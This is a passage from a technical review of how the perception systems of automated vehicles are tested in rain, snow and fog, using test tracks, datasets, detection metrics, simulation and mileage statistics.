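| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.75 | 0.23 | At or below the low end of real rain |
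| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.55 | 0.25 | At or below the low end of real rain |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.31 | 0.43 | Close to real rain |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.87 | 0.69 | Higher than in real rain |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.34 | 0.46 | Close to real rain |

At a single setting, one path received two and a half times as much rain as another. The operator labelled the setting "drizzle", but the rain on five of the six paths would count as heavy under the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's lexicon. Much of the water also fell as small, slow drops, possibly because the nozzles broke it up too finely.

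Xia and colleagues recommend Paths IV and VI. A simpler check of how evenly the rain fell along each path led to the same two, so the more elaborate method has not yet changed the choice of paths. It does give testers more information about the paths they reject. Path V had the most realistic drops but the wrong lidar response, so testers cannot rely on drop measurements alone.

The margins of error look too narrow. On Path IV, the margin of 0.31 mm/h describes the uncertainty of the average, but rainfall at individual points typically differed from that average by about 1.9 mm/h. ROADVIEW's researchers judged their disdrometer unsuitable for measuring the intensity of artificial rain, and Xia and colleagues used a disdrometer for this purpose, though a different model. The lidar comparison is one of the inputs to the final score, so it cannot independently confirm that score. Researchers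 should next test whether a detector's miss rate on a recommended path predicts its miss rate in real rain, ideally at another facility and above 20 mm/h.

### Whole cars in artificial rain

Whole-car tests show whether a weaker signal leads to a crash. In 2021, the American motoring organisation AAA tested driver-assistance systems in simulated moderate to heavy rain. Cars with automatic emergency braking hit a stopped vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h), according to Michigan Business Network's *Rained Out* (2021). AAA's *Rained Out* reports that they did so in 33% of runs at 35 mph (56 km/h), and that cars with lane-keeping assistance left their lane 69% of the time.

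According to CarPro, AAA sprayed its simulated rain from a nozzle above the windscreen, and none of it reached the road or the tyres. The test therefore measured the effect of water on the windscreen and the camera behind it, but not the effect of a slippery road. A radar in the front grille would have stayed mostly dry. Braking from 56 km/h takes about 18 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.7 and 31 metres with 0.4, so some cars that stopped in time on AAA's dry track might have crashed on a wet one. The percentages come from driver-assistance systems of 2021 or earlier and should not be applied to the driverless taxis of 2026.

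Testing organisations have been slow to add rain to their routine tests. When AAA (2025) tested pedestrian detection in cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years, it varied the lighting and the dummy's clothing, but not the weather. *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024), from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), rules out testing in rain, snow or fog. The German motoring club ADAC has tested emergency braking in rain and fog, with a stationary car and a crossing pedestrian as targets. 4activeSystems' *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog* reports that performance varied between systems, but the cars travelled at only 30 km/h.

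Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, now considers whether crash-avoidance systems keep working in rain, fog, dirt and ice. Manufacturers can often demonstrate this with data from public roads instead of a track test, as *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* explains. A car can therefore earn a good rating without an independent tester having watched it brake in the rain.

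Water supply limits how many runs a track can offer. Jtown can produce 50 mm/h of rain along its full length for 30 minutes, and then needs about two hours to refill. If each run takes two minutes, testers get 15 runs per filling. A car that passed all 15 could still have a failure rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure, or some 50 hours at the track, for one scenario. Five rain settings, four kinds of lighting, five distances and ten kinds of target would make 1,000 scenarios, and these would still omit any combination nobody had thought of.

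Closed tracks also lack ordinary traffic. K-City, a mock town for testing automated vehicles in South Korea, reproduces more of it than most. The Asia Business Daily's *Facility Advancement for Developing 'Fully Autonomous Vehicles'* reported that its second phase added artificial rain and fog, and areas where cars mix with bicycles and pedestrians. A third phase added ramps and ways to reproduce congestion and merging, according to The Asia Business Daily's *K-City Reborn as an Autonomous Driving Demonstration Platform*. Even there, the cyclists follow a test plan, whereas cyclists on public roads may swerve round a puddle or ride with their heads down.

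### Snow and ice tracks

To test grip, engineers can use natural snow and ice that track staff have prepared. A Bosch map of a winter track shows a 300-metre strip of polished ice, areas of packed snow and a "checkerboard" of alternating ice and asphalt. Mercedes-Benz, which tests near Arjeplog in northern Sweden, reports that the surfaces there stay fairly constant all winter. Engineers can therefore repeat a braking test there much as they would a rain test in a chamber.

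*Testing of AEB in winter conditions* compared automatic emergency braking on asphalt and snow at a proving ground in northern Sweden. Robots worked the steering and pedals so that each approach to a dummy car was nearly identical, and the results differed noticeably between the surfaces. The Swedish tests mainly varied the car's grip and AAA's experiment impaired only its view, but real snowfall often impairs both at once.

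ROADVIEW ran a braking test on a 12% downhill slope, according to CORDIS's *Robust Automated Driving in Extreme Weather*. At a friction coefficient of 0.2, a car braking from 30 km/h needs about 18 metres to stop on level ground but 44 metres on that slope, excluding reaction time. If the coefficient fell below 0.12, the car could not stop on the slope.

AlphaGalileo reported that researchers at Pudasjärvi Airport in Finland measured the braking distances of heavy vehicles at below −20 °C to provide reference values. Ice is usually most slippery close to its melting point, so braking distances measured in deep cold may be shorter than those in a city where the temperature is around 0 °C.

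ROADVIEW's final results, presented in August 2026, are mostly about individual components. According to CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow*, software that removes rain, fog and snow from lidar data improved object detection by up to 2% and the labelling of each point by object or surface type by about 5%. CCAM gives no rate of missed pedestrians or collisions for the complete vehicle. The project tested its technology in a German weather hall that can produce rain at 120 mm/h and fog that reduces visibility to about 7 metres. It also tested slipperiness detection and positioning without satellites in Lapland in January 2026, according to the National Land Survey of Finland.

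ROADVIEW produced rain and fog artificially but had to record its snow data outdoors, in Finland. Realistic snow is harder to make because natural flakes vary in shape, density and wetness, while ordinary snow guns spray droplets that freeze into small, dense grains. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Adverse Weather Automated-driving Research Environment* describes an indoor facility that the company is developing with the Spanish testing company Applus+ IDIADA to combine snow with rain, fog, glare and driving scenarios. Results from such a facility will be hard to apply to real roads until its snow has been checked against natural snow, as ROADVIEW and Xia and colleagues checked artificial rain.

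Researchers have to wait for suitable weather. TechWorks' *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* analysed 30 seconds of data from a heavy snowfall in February 2024 and found that the lidar's average measured range was shorter than in clear weather, although the scene had not changed. Aksoy (2025), who coordinated ROADVIEW, presented measurements of wet, sticky snow building up on the sensors of a vehicle driving at moderate speed. The radar deteriorated too, but more gradually.

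Ice can take hours to build up, much longer than most of these experiments last. Weihmayr and colleagues recorded for five seconds per setting, the stationary lidar tests in Japan lasted ten minutes each, and Jtown's water runs out after half an hour. A self-driving taxi may spend ten hours on the road while slush collects behind its bumper, melts near a heater and freezes again over a sensor. Developers still have to drive in real winter conditions to find out how this affects the taxi's perception.

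## Recorded, edited and simulated weather

Engineers can replay a recorded winter drive through every new version of a perception system and check the output against human-reviewed labels. But a recording contains only the weather of that day. To study other conditions, such as the same street in thicker fog at dusk, researchers edit recordings made in clear weather or simulate the whole scene. This lets them choose the weather, but the results depend on how well they imitate it.

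### Driving data from real storms

Public driving datasets contained almost no snow until 2020. Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues (2020) introduced a winter dataset, CADC, in *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset*. They noted that KITTI, a 2012 dataset still widely used, contained only clear weather, and that two larger datasets, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, had no snow.

| Dataset | Contents | Bad weather |
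|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 4,006 camera images | About 1,000 images each of fog, rain, snow and night |
| Seeing Through Fog | Data from several kinds of sensor, with boxes around objects | Rain, fog and snow, none of it severe |
| CADC | 7,000 labelled frames from eight cameras and a lidar | Light to extreme snowfall, with snow-covered roads in 57 of 75 sequences |
| WADS | 1,828 lidar scans with a label on every point | Severe snow |
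| K-Radar | Camera, lidar and radar data | Fog, rain, sleet and snow |
| CATS-V2V | 100 half-minute clips from two cars | 20 clips in rain, 20 in snow and 10 in fog |

The ACDC figures come from *ICM* (2026) and the size of WADS from *LiSnowNet* (2022). *DSOR* (2021) describes Seeing Through Fog, also called DENSE, as containing no severe weather.

These datasets are small. Pitropov and colleagues drove about 20 kilometres around Waterloo, Ontario, over three days. The labelling company Scale AI drew 3D boxes around the road users in one lidar frame every 0.3 seconds. At that rate, 7,000 frames cover about 35 minutes. Cyclists appear 265 times, equivalent to one cyclist staying in view for 80 seconds.

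Nobody can give a single figure for the share of heavy snow in these datasets, because each research group grades snow differently. CADC's grades are based on the number of snowflakes the lidar detected close to the car, with "extreme" starting at 750. A lidar with more beams would probably detect more flakes in the same storm, so the grade can't be converted to visibility or millimetres per hour. *CF-YOLO* (2022) grades 2,100 real images by how much of each object the snow covers. *LIORNet* (2026) uses recordings from ordinary snowfall and from periods under official heavy-snow warnings, so outsiders can at least look up what the warnings meant.

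For *CATS-V2V*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) drove two cars through ten places, each in ten kinds of weather and light. An engineer can therefore compare the same junction on a clear day and a snowy night, though the traffic will be different. The snow clips total ten minutes, and the researchers published no detection scores with the data.

Labels are also less reliable in bad weather. Annotators work from what the sensors recorded, so if snow hid a pedestrian from every sensor throughout a clip, they won't label her, and a detector that misses her won't be marked wrong. ACDC pairs each bad-weather image with a clear view of the same place, which can help annotators identify a buried kerb but not a pedestrian who was there only during the bad-weather recording.

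Some teams now use AI to draft the labels. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) does this for a small camera dataset covering 25 combinations of route with weather or lighting. For their benchmark based on K-Radar, Yan and colleagues had AI models write questions and answers about each scene, which human annotators corrected. One of those models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, later scored highest among the off-the-shelf models on all three parts of the benchmark. It may be the best model, but annotators can also miss a mistake in a plausible draft, and the model that made the mistake would then be marked correct for repeating it.

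### Average precision and F1

A detection usually counts as correct if its class is right and its box overlaps the labelled box by at least 50%. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

Suppose an image contains four pedestrians and a detector returns five boxes. The table lists the boxes ranked by confidence, with precision and recall recalculated after each one.

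| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.70 | No | 67% | 50% |
| 0.60 | Yes | 75% | 75% |
| 0.40 | No | 60% | 75% |

F1 combines precision and recall at one confidence threshold. Its formula is 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of correct detections, *FP* the number of false ones and *FN* the number of missed objects. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector keeps four boxes, three of them correct, and misses one pedestrian, so its F1 is 6/8, or 0.75. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false detection but also removes a correctly detected pedestrian, and F1 falls to 0.67.

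Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds at once and is the area under a graph of precision against recall. Each correct detection here adds a quarter to recall, so AP is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0.75, or about 0.69. The fourth pedestrian adds nothing because the detector never finds her. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP across classes, such as cars and pedestrians.

### How far the scores fall

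Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors on clear daytime images from a dataset called BDD100K, then tested them on ACDC without further training. These are the results for YOLO11m, the detector with the best scores:

| Condition | mAP | Share of pedestrians found |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.68 | 55% |
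| Fog | 0.69 | 45% |
| Rain | 0.52 | 42% |
| Snow | 0.52 | 47% |
| Night | 0.32 | 36% |

Fog did not lower the detector's mean average precision (mAP), but the detector found noticeably fewer pedestrians in it. The average did not fall because the scores for buses and trucks rose, though the fog images contained only 23 buses. In snow, the score for cars did not fall. Buses and trucks accounted for about nine-tenths of the drop in mAP, although they made up only 241 of the 3,390 labelled objects.

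The clear-day score comes from a different dataset, so the gaps between it and the other scores reflect different roads and cameras as well as weather. The rain result needs particular care because Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images, but ACDC has only about 1,000 for each condition. Some of the images may be duplicates or may not show rain.

The detector's confidence scores stayed accurate in all these weather conditions, differing on average from the actual share of correct detections by about two percentage points or less. They could stay accurate even in snow, where the detector missed more than half of the pedestrians, because a missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no confidence score. A vehicle that relies on these scores to monitor its own perception could therefore fail to detect the problem.

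Researchers also report how much of its clear-weather score a detector keeps in bad weather, which can favour a weaker detector. Faster R-CNN, an older design, kept 80% of its score across the four bad conditions, while YOLO11m kept 75%. But YOLO11m had the higher average score in those conditions, at 0.51 against 0.45.

Lidar results for vehicle detection in heavy snow conflict. Yang and Bos cite an earlier study in which detection fell by up to 50%. That study pooled CADC and WADS with Boreas, a dataset recorded over several seasons, and RADIATE, which focuses on radar. The four groups used different lidars, so part of the fall may come from the equipment. Yang and Bos analysed CADC and their own Michigan recordings separately, and found that detection improved in heavier snowfall. In both datasets, the number of lidar points on a car predicted detection far better than the amount of falling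 snow did.

### A good score can hide a dangerous miss

AP and F1 give a parked car 15 metres ahead the same weight as one 70 metres away. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from three consecutive KITTI frames with light fog and some darkness added. Four vehicles were in view. The detector found two in the first frame, one in the second and two in the third, so F1 went from 0.67 to 0.40 and back to 0.67. The score recovered because the detector found a more distant vehicle in the third frame, but it still missed the nearest parked vehicle, which it had lost in the second.

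The timing of missed detections also matters. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and a pedestrian is in view for 20 seconds. A detector that misses her in ten of the 200 images has a recall of 95%, whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. Tracking software can bridge scattered misses, but ten consecutive misses leave her undetected for a full second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car that should have detected her at 40 metres would then hit her at about 23 km/h.

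A detector can also lose many points by missing parked cars on the far side of the road without making the vehicle any less safe. A more useful measure of safety is whether the vehicle detects each relevant person early enough to stop and keeps tracking them until the danger has passed.

### Adding weather to clear images

Early edits were simple. *Deep Dense Multi-scale Network for Snow Removal Using Semantic and Geometric Priors* (2021) used Photoshop to add light, medium and heavy snow to KITTI images. More recent methods account for each object's distance.

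Li and colleagues used this approach in ALONSO, a method for finding a detector's capability boundary, the point at which worsening weather stops it from meeting its requirement. They edited all 7,481 labelled KITTI training images. Software estimated the distance to every point in each image and identified surfaces such as the road. They could then vary fog, darkness, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine levels from none to full strength. The thickest fog had an extinction coefficient of 0.06 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 50 metres.

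Each of the 4,201 weather settings combined up to three conditions, but never rain with falling snow. The original labels remained valid in all of them, so a car hidden by fog still counted as missed if it went undetected. This avoids the main weakness of labels made from real bad-weather recordings.

The researchers tested three existing detectors without retraining them. At each setting, a detector passed if its F1 score for cars, vans and trucks across the whole image set was at least 0.65.

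| Detector | F1 in clear weather | F1 in medium fog and full darkness | Settings passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 (72%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 (54%) |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 (12%) |

YOLO11s had the best score in clear weather, but it was the only detector to fail in this mixture of fog and darkness, where it missed the requirement by less than 0.01. A developer who chose a detector by its clear-weather score would have picked the wrong one for these conditions. Such reversals were uncommon. Faster R-CNN passed where YOLO11s failed at only 28 of the 4,201 settings, while YOLO11s passed where Faster R-CNN failed at 769.

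The researchers set the requirement at 0.65 because that was the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three detectors reached in clear weather, so it has no particular connection to safety. They did not score pedestrian detection.

### Finding the boundary with fewer tests

Three conditions at nine levels each make 729 combinations, and testing each one requires running the detector on all 7,481 images. ALONSO reduces the work with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses nearby results to estimate the F1 at untested combinations and the uncertainty of each estimate. After each test, ALONSO chooses the next combination by how much its result should reduce uncertainty about which combinations pass. It stops after three updates in a row with no more than 10% of the combinations in doubt.

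This took 69 tests on average, about a tenth of the full set. In 188 of 190 trials, the method misclassified at most 5% of the failing settings and at most 5% of the passing ones. In each of the other two, it missed one failing setting, out of six in one trial and thirteen in the other. Such small groups of failures are easy to overlook and may be what a safety engineer is looking for.

Li and colleagues also tried to predict the boundary for a single new image from similar images taken on the same drive. They predicted 78% of the pass or fail results correctly without testing the new image, and 82% after four tests on it. Even with four tests, they wrongly passed 16% of the failing settings. Predictions were much worse when they left out an entire stretch of road. Copying the result from the most similar image was then wrong 39% of the time, compared with 24% when they left out images at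 random. The method therefore depends heavily on having data from almost the same spot.

### Reusing evidence after a software change

The most important result for safety validation is that one detector's boundary poorly predicted another detector's results in tests by Li and colleagues. They got 34.5% of these predictions wrong, compared with 0.95% when they used tests on the same detector.

They then tried to correct for one detector being better overall by assuming that all three had the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses and differed only by a constant amount. This reduced the error to 12.3% with the same number of tests, and to 5.2% with three times as many. A constant correction cannot represent a detector that performs better in fog but worse in darkness.

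Retraining a perception network in effect produces a new detector. Weather test results from the old version may no longer show where the new one fails, even if it scores better on average. An update that improves detection in rain could reduce it in fog at night, and the developer might not notice until someone tests that combination.

The 34.5% figure probably overstates the problem for a routine update. The three detectors have different designs, whereas two successive versions of one company's software may share most of their code and training data. Li and colleagues did not test successive versions, so the size of the error after a routine update is unknown. A developer could measure it by testing the new version at a sample of settings, including some where the old version passed comfortably. If the results match, the developer has a case for keeping the rest of the evidence. If they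 differ, ALONSO could map a new boundary with about half a million image evaluations instead of 5.5 million.

Recordings of real weather and track measurements of how much light a given fog removes stay valid when the software changes, but the detection results obtained from them do not.

### Full simulation

In a full simulator, engineers can change the road, the traffic and the weather, and let the vehicle's decisions affect what happens next. Vassilev and colleagues, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used the open-source simulator CARLA to study a car approaching a stop sign at 48 km/h. They varied cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and direction, at three levels each, and combined these with four degrees to which the sign was obstructed. This gave 972 scenarios, and they later added 1,056 harsher or more varied ones.

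The pass criterion reflects safety more closely than an average score does. Five detectors examined each image, and their average confidence that the sign was there had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance. It then had to stay above that level, because a vehicle that stops detecting a hazard might stop braking. Fog and low light impaired detection the most, especially when something partly hid the sign.

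The study used the dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 metres throughout, even in simulated rain, though its own figure for very slippery wet asphalt is about twice as long. A detector that recognised the sign at 30 metres in the rain would therefore pass the test, even though the car might not be able to stop in time. The study did not test snow. All five detectors were also trained on the same collection of everyday photographs, so they could agree with one another and all be wrong.

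Simulators can also measure the outcome of a whole manoeuvre. In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) placed cubes in front of a simulated railway locomotive and recorded whether it stopped safely or crashed. It stopped for most of the small cubes but failed to detect some of the largest ones, because its software did not group their lidar points into a single object. In other runs it stopped for cubes on the next track, because its map described the curves too coarsely. The weather was always clear, but the same method would show whether a half-second delay in detection caused by snow leads to a collision.

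### Generative world models

A generative world model is a neural network that learns from recorded driving how scenes look and change, and produces new ones. A developer can ask for a particular street in heavy snow, or turn a recorded summer drive into a winter one. Waymo announced such a model in February 2026, and its demonstrations included snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Such scenes are attractive for testing because a fleet in San Francisco could almost never record them.

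A safety test needs more than convincing pictures. In ALONSO, the fog has a known extinction coefficient, so engineers can relate a failure to a visibility in metres. Snow that a network generates from a text prompt has no known coefficient unless someone measures it afterwards. The network may also add or remove a pedestrian while changing the weather, which would make the labels wrong. If its training videos contained little heavy snow, it has to extrapolate in the conditions developers most want to test.

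Vassilev and colleagues note that companies and researchers are looking to synthetic data for training perception systems, but warn that it can worsen performance on real roads.

### Checking artificial weather against the real thing

The simplest check is to ask people whether the weather looks real, as researchers have done with some rendered rain. The answers are weak evidence of how a detector will perform, because it can respond to details that people ignore.

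A stronger check is to train a detector on artificial weather and test it in real weather. Anand, Lohani and colleagues did this for lidar in *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026). They added simulated snow to clear KITTI scans, using a physical model of how flakes scatter light and a neural network to adjust the brightness of the echoes. They trained the same detector on different sets of 4,000 scans and tested it on scans of real snow from CADC. The scores are average precision out of 100, with a strict 70% overlap requirement.

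| Training data | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 6.8 | 11.2 |
| Simulated snow | 28.4 | 25.8 |
| Half clear weather, half real snow | 32.6 | 27.4 |
| Half simulated snow, half real snow | 39.5 | 34.9 |
| Real snow | 47.9 | 41.6 |

Simulated snow closed about half the gap between training in clear weather and training in real snow, and it was a useful supplement when real snow data was scarce. Part of the remaining gap is due to differences other than the realism of the snow. KITTI and CADC used different lidars in different countries, and the real-snow detector was trained on data from the same three-day collection as its test data.

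These results support using simulated snow for training, but a simulator used for testing has to make a given detector fail in the same situations as real weather does. Simulated snow that is much too thick can still be useful for training, but a test that used it would reject safe vehicles. Vassilev and colleagues compared their simulations with a small number of drives in a real car and found that detection worsened broadly as expected. That is encouraging, but a simulator can correctly predict that detection will worsen and still be badly wrong about how much. Li and colleagues leave open whether ALONSO's boundaries hold in natural weather on a new route.

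### Shared blind spots

A simulator cannot reveal a failure whose cause it leaves out. In their paper on CATS-V2V, Li and colleagues concluded that simulation cannot yet fully reproduce how bad weather affects sensors. Suppose that in every 1,000 encounters with pedestrians in real snow, a vehicle misses two because of falling flakes and eight because of slush on a lens. A simulator that models only the flakes will give a miss rate of 0.2%, when the true rate is 1%. After a million simulated encounters, the statistical margin of error is about 0.01 percentage points, but the estimate is still only one-fifth of the true rate.

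If the developer then improves the software until snowflakes cause 90% fewer missed pedestrians, the simulated miss rate falls from 0.2% to 0.02%, but the real rate falls only from 1% to 0.82%. These figures are invented. The problem grows whenever developers train and test in the same simulator, because training removes the failures that the simulator can produce and leaves the others. Panwar and colleagues, for example, measured the benefit of training on simulated fog by testing in fog from the same simulation.

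The software that generates the weather can also share a weakness with the software under test. Editing fog into an image requires an estimate of how far away each object is, usually from another neural network. If that network estimates that a pedestrian in a dark coat is 25 metres away when she is 40 metres away, ALONSO's thickest fog would let through about two and a half times as much of her light as it should, making her easier to detect in the test than on the road. Two networks trained on similar images may well both make errors with dark coats, so the edit would add too little fog over the people the detector is most likely to miss.

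Developers can reduce this risk by withholding some real recordings from everyone who builds the simulator or trains the detector. They could then edit a clear recording to match real fog at the same place, run one detector on both foggy versions, and compare which objects it misses. CATS-V2V suits this test because it includes clear and foggy drives through each of its ten locations. However, its fog clips total five minutes, which may be enough to expose a badly wrong simulator but is far too little to compare how often a detector makes a rare mistake.

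## How many miles in snow would be enough

Test miles in real snow are realistic, since they include the slush that a simulator may leave out, but it is hard to drive enough of them. Deaths and serious injuries are so rare per mile that a developer has to drive a very long way before their absence is much evidence of safety, and snow makes up only a small part of most driving.

### The 3/*n* rule

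Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability *p* of failing in every mile, regardless of what happens in the other miles. Its chance of completing one mile without a failure is 1 − *p*, so its chance of completing *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−*pn*) when *p* is small.

To claim 95% confidence, testers rule out every failure rate per mile, *p*, that would have made *n* miles without a failure less than 5% likely. The borderline rate satisfies exp(−*pn*) = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 miles without a failure, for example, testers can claim a failure rate below one per 1,000 miles. If one failure occurs, the 3 becomes 4.7, and after two it becomes 6.3.

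The best-known use of this rule is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, to calculate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

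That is the most favourable case, because it assumes nobody dies. If the fleet were truly 20% safer than human drivers, it would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show how safe a vehicle is, in terms of deaths and injuries, before it goes on sale.

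These figures are for vehicles that can drive in all the conditions a human can, which is roughly Level 5. The formulas also work for a more limited vehicle, or for a single kind of weather, if the benchmark changes to match.

### Applying the rule to snow

If the benchmark in snow is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, dividing 3 by this rate gives 250 million miles that the cars must drive in snow without a death. A fleet that does 1% of its driving in snow would have to cover 25 billion miles in total, which would take RAND's hundred cars more than 1,100 years. A developer can skip most of the other 99% by sending its cars to snowy places, but they must still drive the 250 million miles in snow.

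The right benchmark is the human death rate in snow, which may be quite different from the rate in all weather. If the snow rate were twice as high, the requirement would halve from 250 million miles to 125 million. Accepting 50% confidence, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, would reduce the original 250 million to 58 million.

In October 2025, Waymo reported "tens of thousands of miles" in snowy conditions, from places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. If the total was 50,000 miles without a crash, the rule of three puts the crash rate at no more than one per 17,000 miles. American drivers had about one reported crash per 526,000 miles in 2013, so the limit would have to be about 30 times lower to show that the cars crash no more often than people, let alone that they kill no more often. A vehicle that crashed ten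 times as often as people would still have a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash.

Waymo described the miles as training experience, not as proof of safety, and its validation also includes closed tracks and simulation. The total has presumably grown since, though little of the growth came from Denver. Westword's *Will Denver’s Snowless Winter Affect Waymo’s Rollout?* reported in March 2026 that the city had just had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century, while a dozen Waymo cars were mapping it with people in the driver's seat. Waymo pointed instead to heavy snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast.

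A supervised mile doesn't count as failure-free if a human took over to prevent a collision. The developer has to work out what the car would have done without the human, usually by simulating the next few seconds, so the quality of the simulator matters here too.

The rule also assumes that miles are independent, but miles driven in the same snowstorm share its temperature, wetness and wind. Suppose the 50,000 miles came from 20 storms, and that one type of wet, sticky snow reliably blinds the sensors. For this hazard, the sample size is closer to 20 than to 50,000. Even if all 20 storms passed without trouble, up to 14% of future storms could be of the dangerous type, at 95% confidence. Driving more miles in the same storms would barely lower that figure.

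### What a good average can hide

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) expresses a fleet's overall failure rate as the average of its rates in each type of scenario, weighted by how often that type occurs in real driving. If 1% of driving is in snow, a fleet with an overall rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles could have a rate as high as 120 in snow. Suppose a vehicle's death rate in snow is 30 times the benchmark, and it never kills anyone in clear weather. In a test of 250 million miles, it would drive 2.5 million miles in snow and cause 0.9 deaths on average. It would have a 41% chance of causing no deaths and passing the test.

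The average crash rate also changes when the fleet moves to a city with more or less snow, even if the vehicle stays the same. The invented system has 1 crash per million miles on clear days and 40 in snow, against 2 and 4 for human drivers. In a city where 0.1% of driving is in snow, it has 1.04 crashes per million miles, about half the human rate of 2.00. In a city where the share is 5%, it has 2.95, which is 40% above the human rate of 2.10. A regulator in the second city who relied on the first city's average would approve a system more dangerous than the drivers it replaced.

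The largest published driverless record includes very little driving in snow. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March, and the Waymo safety dashboard shows that they were driven in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Those miles are less than a hundredth of the 25 billion calculated above, and much less than 1% of driving in those cities is in snow.

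### Two sensors in the same storm

Developers often hope to avoid driving this many miles by using several sensors. Showing directly that a system misses no more than one object in a million takes about 3 million encounters without a miss. But if two sensors fail independently, each can miss one object in 1,000, and showing that takes about 3,000 encounters per sensor, again without a miss. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for independent sensing subsystems, such as one that can drive with only radar and lidar, because two subsystems are unlikely to fail at once.

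Multiplying the two sensors' miss rates gives too low a figure when bad weather impairs both, as the snow squall did to the camera and lidar. In a more extreme case, each sensor misses one object in 1,000 overall, but all the misses happen in the 1% of the time when the weather is bad, so its miss rate in bad weather is one in ten. If the two sensors' misses are independent of each other in bad weather, both miss the same object one time in 100 in those conditions, or one in 10,000 overall.

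| Number of sensors | All sensors miss, if misses are independent | All sensors miss, if every miss falls in the same 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

Each extra sensor reduces the combined miss rate by a factor of ten instead of a thousand. Even this is optimistic, because the sensors may not fail independently within the storm. If the heaviest bursts of snow blind two sensors at the same moments, their combined miss rate could approach one in 1,000, and the second sensor would add almost nothing.

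The probability that two sensors both miss is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance, which measures how much their misses coincide. In the two-sensor example, a correlation of about 0.1, which many engineers would call weak, makes a joint miss a hundred times more likely than if the misses were independent. When misses are rare, a small correlation matters far more than the sensors' individual miss rates.

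*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) accepts separate targets for each sensor as a way to reduce testing, provided that the developer verifies independence or models the dependence. It describes work that used two models to derive requirements for individual sensors. The binomial model treats sensor errors as independent. The beta-binomial model lets the error probability vary between situations, so errors cluster.

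Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) relied on sensor errors being nearly independent, while acknowledging that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar. Problems other than weather can also affect several sensors at once. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), radar and lidar software can both struggle to separate a stationary object from its background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* adds calibration errors, which can misalign the sensors' data while every sensor appears healthy.

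The neural networks that interpret the data may also make the same mistakes as each other. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) therefore tests whether different networks' errors are correlated on simple classification problems.

Detecting a dependence this strong takes little data. In the example, 1,000 encounters recorded by both sensors in bad weather would include about ten joint misses, whereas a joint miss rate of one in a million would give practically none. The developer has to record both sensors at the same time and use some other means to find the objects that both sensors missed.

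### Counting crashes and near misses

Crashes are far more common than deaths, so estimating the crash rate takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock used the injury and crash rates below, which cover all weather.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean snow miles needed | Total miles if 1% are in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.2 (assumed) | 250 million | 25 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 390 million |
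| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 160 million |

A fleet of a thousand taxis could drive the miles required in the last row in one winter. If each taxi covered 150 miles a day, the fleet would drive 3 million miles in 20 snowy days. One crash during the test would raise the requirement to about 2.5 million miles, which is still less than the fleet would drive in those 20 days. Showing that the fleet is 20% better than people, rather than just no worse, would take about 65 million miles.

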